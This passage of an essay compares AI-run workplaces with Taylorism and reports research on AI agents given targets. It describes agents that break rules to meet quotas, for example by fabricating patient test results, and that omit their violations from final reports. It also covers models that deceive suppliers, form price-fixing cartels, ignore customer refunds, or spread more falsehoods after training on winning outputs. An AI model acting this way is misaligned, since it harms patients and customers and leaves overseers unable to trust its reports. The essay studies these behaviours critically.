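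Suppose that 1,000 companies reorganize around AI, and that 50 do very badly, 50 do very well and 900 see little change. If the news covers half of the extreme cases but only one in a hundred of the others, readers will see 50 stories about extreme results and 9 about little change. They would conclude that AI nearly always helps or harms a company a great deal, even though 90% of the companies saw little change.

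Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this bias because they did not need anyone to volunteer a story. But they could study only developers with public activity, and most companies keep their code private. To get a fairer sample of reorganizations, researchers would have to list the companies before the results are known, then follow all of them, including the ones where little happens.

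## Tests of AI agents given targets, and the loss of human resistance

News coverage favours companies where AI did very well or very badly. Controlled tests can avoid this bias if researchers choose the models and tasks in advance and count every run. Several recent tests gave something like an employee's quota to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Agents have no wages to protect, so if people gamed their targets only because they feared a rate cut or dismissal, agents should not do it.

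### Targets that honest work would miss

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 simulated jobs, nearly half of them in health care or drug trials. Each agent got a role, rules, files and a performance target. For example, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but the database held only 30. An honest agent would invite the 30 and report the shortfall. One model, MiniMax M2.7, decided without evidence that another 25 patients had faulty test results, and replaced the results with invented ones.

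Four AI models judged each run. Li and colleagues counted a violation when the median judge thought the agent had deliberately broken a rule to reach its target. They tested 12 models, and for nine of them they also tested a 2025 predecessor:

| Model family | Violations, earlier model | Violations, later model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.5, then 4.7) | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT (5.1, then 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% |
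| GLM (4.6, then 5.1) | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, large (3-Max, then 3.6-Max) | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2 (0905, then 2.6) | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax (M2, then M2.7) | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, small (3-30B, then 3.6-27B) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Gemini Pro (3.0, then 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Grok (4.1, then 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% |

The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, although only the rises for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain. A firm therefore can't count on the next model to be more honest. Claude's results show that low rates are possible, but a model with no violations in 80 runs could still fail in almost 9 per cent of such scenarios.

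Each job was worded in two ways, with the user either ordering the agent to reach the target or only mentioning how much depended on it. In the 473 pairs where both runs finished, agents broke the rules 159 times under the order and 139 times under the softer wording. Managers would not reduce rule-breaking much by hinting that they want a result instead of demanding it.

The models could usually tell that they had done wrong. When Li and colleagues asked them to judge their own runs afterwards, seven of the eleven models with any violations called at least 82 per cent of them unethical. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example broke a vase because nothing in its objective protected vases. The agents that Li and colleagues tested did have written rules, but neither the rules nor the ability to recognize violations afterwards reliably stopped them.

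Small changes in an agent's role greatly affected its behaviour. Agents preparing a journal article manipulated the data in 67 per cent of runs, while agents doing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal did so in under 5 per cent. A firm that tested an agent in one department would therefore learn little about how it behaves in another.

Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and its rates do not directly measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, where they can usually reach the target honestly. If a target and a rule conflict on 5 days in 100, and an agent breaks the rule on 30 per cent of those days, it breaks the rule on 1.5 per cent of all days. A firm with a thousand such agents would still average 15 violations a day.

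### Rules that live in a document

In most workplaces, the rules are scattered through manuals and procedures, and nobody repeats them with every request. For *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built seven fictional organizations with 471 internal documents and more than 8,000 chat messages, and gave 12 open models tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. One task might involve a payment that lacked an approval, and another might involve mailboxes that the firm had to keep for a court case. Sometimes the user stated the rule, and sometimes the agent had to find it in a document. In half of these runs, the researchers told the agent to keep going until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

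| | User stated the rule | Rule was in a document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% broke it | 32.2% broke it |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% broke it | 43.6% broke it |

Very few of these violations happened because the agent had not seen the rule. When agents were under pressure to finish, 98 per cent of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. In a sample of runs, the reason agents gave most often was the user's goal. They put the user's request ahead of a rule that the user had no authority to waive.

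The choice of model mattered more than the pressure. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in at least half of their tasks, while the other six did so in about 6 per cent or less. The test was also harsh, since everyone who could approve an exception was away and the agent had no way to ask. A firm could probably prevent some of these violations by giving the agent someone to ask.

Neither benchmark put human employees in the same position, so the rates don't show that agents are less honest than the people they would replace. Employees game targets too, as when Wells Fargo staff opened millions of false accounts. But the results do undermine the hope that gaming would disappear once nobody's wages depended on meeting the target.

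### Training on whatever wins

An agent can also become less honest without facing any conflict between a target and a rule. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Simulated customers, played by another model with 20 different personalities, chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. They did the same with campaign messages and social media posts. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

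After training, Llama's pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56 per cent of the time, and the share that misdescribed the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for success a bargain.

Their own figures only partly fit the name. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, but Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation than before. Under one training method, Qwen's sales hardly improved, yet its misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024. The simulated customers had realistic tastes, at least in sales, since people comparing 925 pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's in 56 per cent of them.

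Both models were small and are now old, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism probably does. The training kept whatever customers liked, including some false statements, even though nobody rewarded falsehood itself. An AI system that kept whichever job advertisements drew the most applicants could start making false claims in the same way.

### When a model runs the business

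Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, tests models on a longer task. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes the test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, handling stock, prices, fees and suppliers, some of whom are hostile. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model started with $500. GPT-6 Sol ended with $14,428 on average, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. None colluded on prices, but all three deceived their suppliers.

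Claude models had behaved inconsistently before that. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped the deception seen in earlier versions and earned less. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 returned to deceptive bargaining and, in other business simulations, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 4.7, which had no violations in Li and colleagues' test, was among the earlier versions that Andon Labs had caught deceiving others, so a clean record on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

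Dishonesty did not reliably increase profits either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished ahead of Opus 5 even though it refunded customers $655 over six competitive runs, compared with Opus 5's $8.54. In one run, Opus 5 had concluded that there was no clear penalty for leaving refund requests unanswered. This was true in the simulation, but real customers could go to their bank or a regulator, or buy their drinks elsewhere.

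Andon Labs also runs two real shops with AI managers and human staff, where the problems have been more mundane. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, set up the utilities, obtained a permit and hired baristas for a café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that on many days the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

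A Claude-based agent called Luna manages a gift shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy, forgot it, and for months gave warnings to an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after people at the lab told it to look up its own rules, and people reviewed the decision. A co-founder thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, also lists false statements about the shop and surveillance of its staff.

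Two shops provide little evidence, especially since many new cafés lose money under human managers too. They are also a poor test of how workers respond to an AI boss. According to Fortune (2026), the lab itself employs Luna's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so they have little reason to hide faster ways of working or fear tougher targets.

The human managers against whom an AI manager would be compared vary widely in ability. Chicago Booth Review's *What Leaders Can Do That Technology Can't* describes a 2023 study of two retail chains by Robert Metcalfe, Alexandre Sollaci and Chad Syverson, which followed managers as they moved between stores. Raising managers from the 10th percentile to the 90th would have increased their stores' productivity by an estimated 22 to 82 per cent. The researchers could not identify what made the good managers better, and neither tenure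 nor pay predicted it. An AI manager of average ability could therefore help the worst stores a lot, but in the best stores it might remove whatever made their managers good.

### AI as a judge of work

A redesign also needs someone to decide whose work is better. An AI system could do this, but it may favour its own output, which researchers call self-preference bias. To guard against this, Li and colleagues excluded each judge model's verdicts on its own runs.

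This bias could mislead a firm about its own redesign. Suppose a person's work is better than the AI's in 60 of 100 comparisons. The AI judge correctly picks the AI's work in the other 40, but also picks it in 15 of the 60. The result is 55 to 45 in the AI's favor, and the firm replaces the person. If the same judge keeps scoring the work, the quality scores will rise even though the work has become worse.

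The bias may be smaller when the judge has a narrow question to answer. Li and colleagues found that counting the judges' verdicts on their own runs would have changed only 6 of 318 classifications. Their judges were looking for specific misconduct, and taking the median of several judges limits the influence of any one of them. In Taylor's bicycle-ball factory, the foreman checked the inspection by slipping in lots with a known number of bad balls. A firm could similarly give its AI judge some work that people had already rated without knowing who or what had produced it.

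### What resistance told managers

Strikes, slow work and resignations cost managers money, but managers sometimes learned from them that a standard was wrong. Thousands of men quit Ford in 1913, revealing trouble that the company's 1912 profits had not shown. The strike at Watertown led Congress to examine the use of the stopwatch. When the Commonwealth Bank of Australia overestimated how much work its voice system had saved, the union's objection exposed the mistake within weeks.

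Workers' resistance was a noisy signal of harm. The cutters in Sialkot discouraged owners from using a die that would have made their firms money, and Roy's colleagues spent nine months fighting a price that they could have met at a higher drill speed. But such a signal can still be useful. Suppose a firm introduces ten new standards, three of which do harm, and workers resist those three and four of the harmless ones. Most of their objections are wrong, yet a manager who investigates only the seven disputed standards will find every harmful one. Without the resistance, the manager has to check all ten or guess.

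How much of this information remains available depends on which jobs AI takes. If AI manages people, they can still quit or slow down. The danger is that the system treats this as a recruitment cost, much as Taylor expected seven in eight pig-iron handlers to be unsuited to the work. It could then record every resignation without collecting any information about why people leave.

If AI agents do the work, nobody gets tired or walks out. An important way agents can still resist is to stop and report that they cannot meet the target honestly. The recruiting agent that invites 30 patients and reports the shortfall tells its manager that the quota is wrong. But Lee and colleagues found that agents that broke a rule often left this out of their final report. Such an omission is worse for a manager than a slowdown, because the task appears complete and nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

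Even a scrupulous agent may object only to the kinds of harm its training covered. The jacket makers in India disliked a count that ignored wrinkles because they cared about the jackets, but an agent might carry out an unwise plan without complaint as long as no rule forbade it. Where AI manages other AI agents, both may also miss the same problems. Instructions can at least improve how AI managers treat the agents under them. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test cited by TechRepublic, telling managers not to coerce those agents reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

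### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can withhold their cooperation. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, institutions have less reason to keep them well off and willing to take part.

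This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each replacement can make sense to the manager who orders it, and a firm that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. A company that needs few workers could also use its profits to lobby for weaker labour law, and a government that collects most of its revenue from such companies may listen. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, human welfare would be an attribute left out of the objective that the need for people's labour had previously kept above its minimum.

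One reply is that courts, voters, customers and owners would still act as checks if every job disappeared. Klarna began recruiting people again after service suffered, without being forced to by a strike. Owners also have good reason to find out when profit is falling even though a measure is improving.

These checks cover different harms. Customers notice slow service and owners notice losses, but neither had much reason to notice that Ford's men went home too tired to read. Laws can cover harms that markets don't address, though they often depend on someone with the standing to complain. Congress banned the stopwatch in army plants after molders struck and unions lobbied for years. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' point that formal controls work partly because people can withhold their labour. But the molders also won partly because they had votes and political contacts, which they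 would have kept even if a machine had taken their jobs.

Another counterargument is that resistance often protected bad practice. Output ceilings cost both Roy and his employer money, and losing that kind of resistance would be a gain. But a firm cannot keep only the justified objections, because managers usually have to look into an objection to learn whether it is justified.

The argument is better supported when it says that a single organization loses information without resistance, since managers in the older cases learned from it. The larger prediction depends on AI replacing most human labour across the economy and on voters failing to respond as it happens, neither of which follows from Taylor's record.

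### Whether AI sells control

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks employers may want the loss of resistance for its own sake. In *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch* (2026), he calls Taylor a con artist who sold factory owners the sight of an obedient workforce. Taylor's methods, he says, hurt workers and left firms worse off, but owners bought them because a large workforce could slack off, organize or sabotage the line. He sees the same motive in executives who insist that staff use AI for everything, even where it raises costs and lowers quality.

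This goes further than Braverman, who thought managers wanted control partly because it made labour cheaper. Doctorow's claim that businesses got worse wherever Taylor's people went is also too sweeping. The boiler overhauls, the slide rule and the high-speed steel were real improvements, and Nelson found that most of the gains in Taylor's client firms came from removing delays. Owners could reasonably pay for that. Today's buyers of AI systems can point to real gains too, for example in customer support.

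Doctorow's claim is better supported for some purchases. Noble's machine-tool makers did care who controlled the programming, and a company that ranks its engineers by how many tokens they use is hardly measuring efficiency. But Amazon and Meta closed their leaderboards fairly soon, and employees suspected that waste was one reason. If cost can end such a scheme within months, control is probably one motive among several. A researcher could test the claim by looking for firms that keep paying for monitoring after learning that it does not raise output.

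Even if only a weaker version of his argument holds, an employer who values obedience will pay for AI agents that are no better at the work than the staff, and will count the lack of objections as a benefit.

### How an AI redesigner would differ from Taylor

AI could avoid some of Taylor's mistakes. He measured time and output, while a modern system could also track defects, injuries, resignations and customer complaints. This should catch many of the losses that older measures missed, but the system could still sacrifice anything nobody had thought to record.

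Asking workers would also be far cheaper, because software could interview every employee each week. How honestly they answered would depend on what they stood to lose. The operators in Bernstein's phone factory left the suggestion boxes empty, and they would probably describe the official method, rather than the one they actually used, to an AI interviewer that reported to the same managers.

A system could try a new rota in a simulation before anyone had to work it, and restore the old one the next day if it failed. That is an advantage over rebuilding a foundry. But a simulation built from company records leaves out whatever the records leave out. Some changes are also hard to undo, because restoring an old job description does not bring back a technician who has taken another job or a skill that someone has stopped practising.

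An AI system that reorganizes work quickly can also repair its mistakes quickly, but its speed makes some of the damage harder to see. If it reorganized the work every week, it could make dozens of further changes before anyone noticed the first mistake. Taylor planned to spread a reorganization over several years, which at least gave people time to object.

Shirangi and Pittinsky suggest that companies adopting AI first concentrate decisions at the top, and that some later use it to help people make more decisions locally while others stay centralized. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new data. A firm that had lost its experienced local managers during the first stage would find it harder to hand decisions back.

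The largest difference may be that many firms would use the same few models. Taylor's associates installed his system differently from one business to the next, so their mistakes mostly stayed local. Suppose 100 firms redesign themselves, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, about five firms make one, and the rest can show them what they did wrong. If all 100 follow one model and share its errors, there is a 5 per cent chance that every firm makes the same serious error.

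The expected number of failures is five either way. Actual firms would fall between the two cases, since Li and colleagues found that models behave quite differently in slightly different roles. The developer could correct a shared flaw everywhere at once, much faster than good practices spread between the textile firms near Mumbai. But someone would have to notice the flaw first, and few unaffected firms would be left to compare with or to hire experienced people from.
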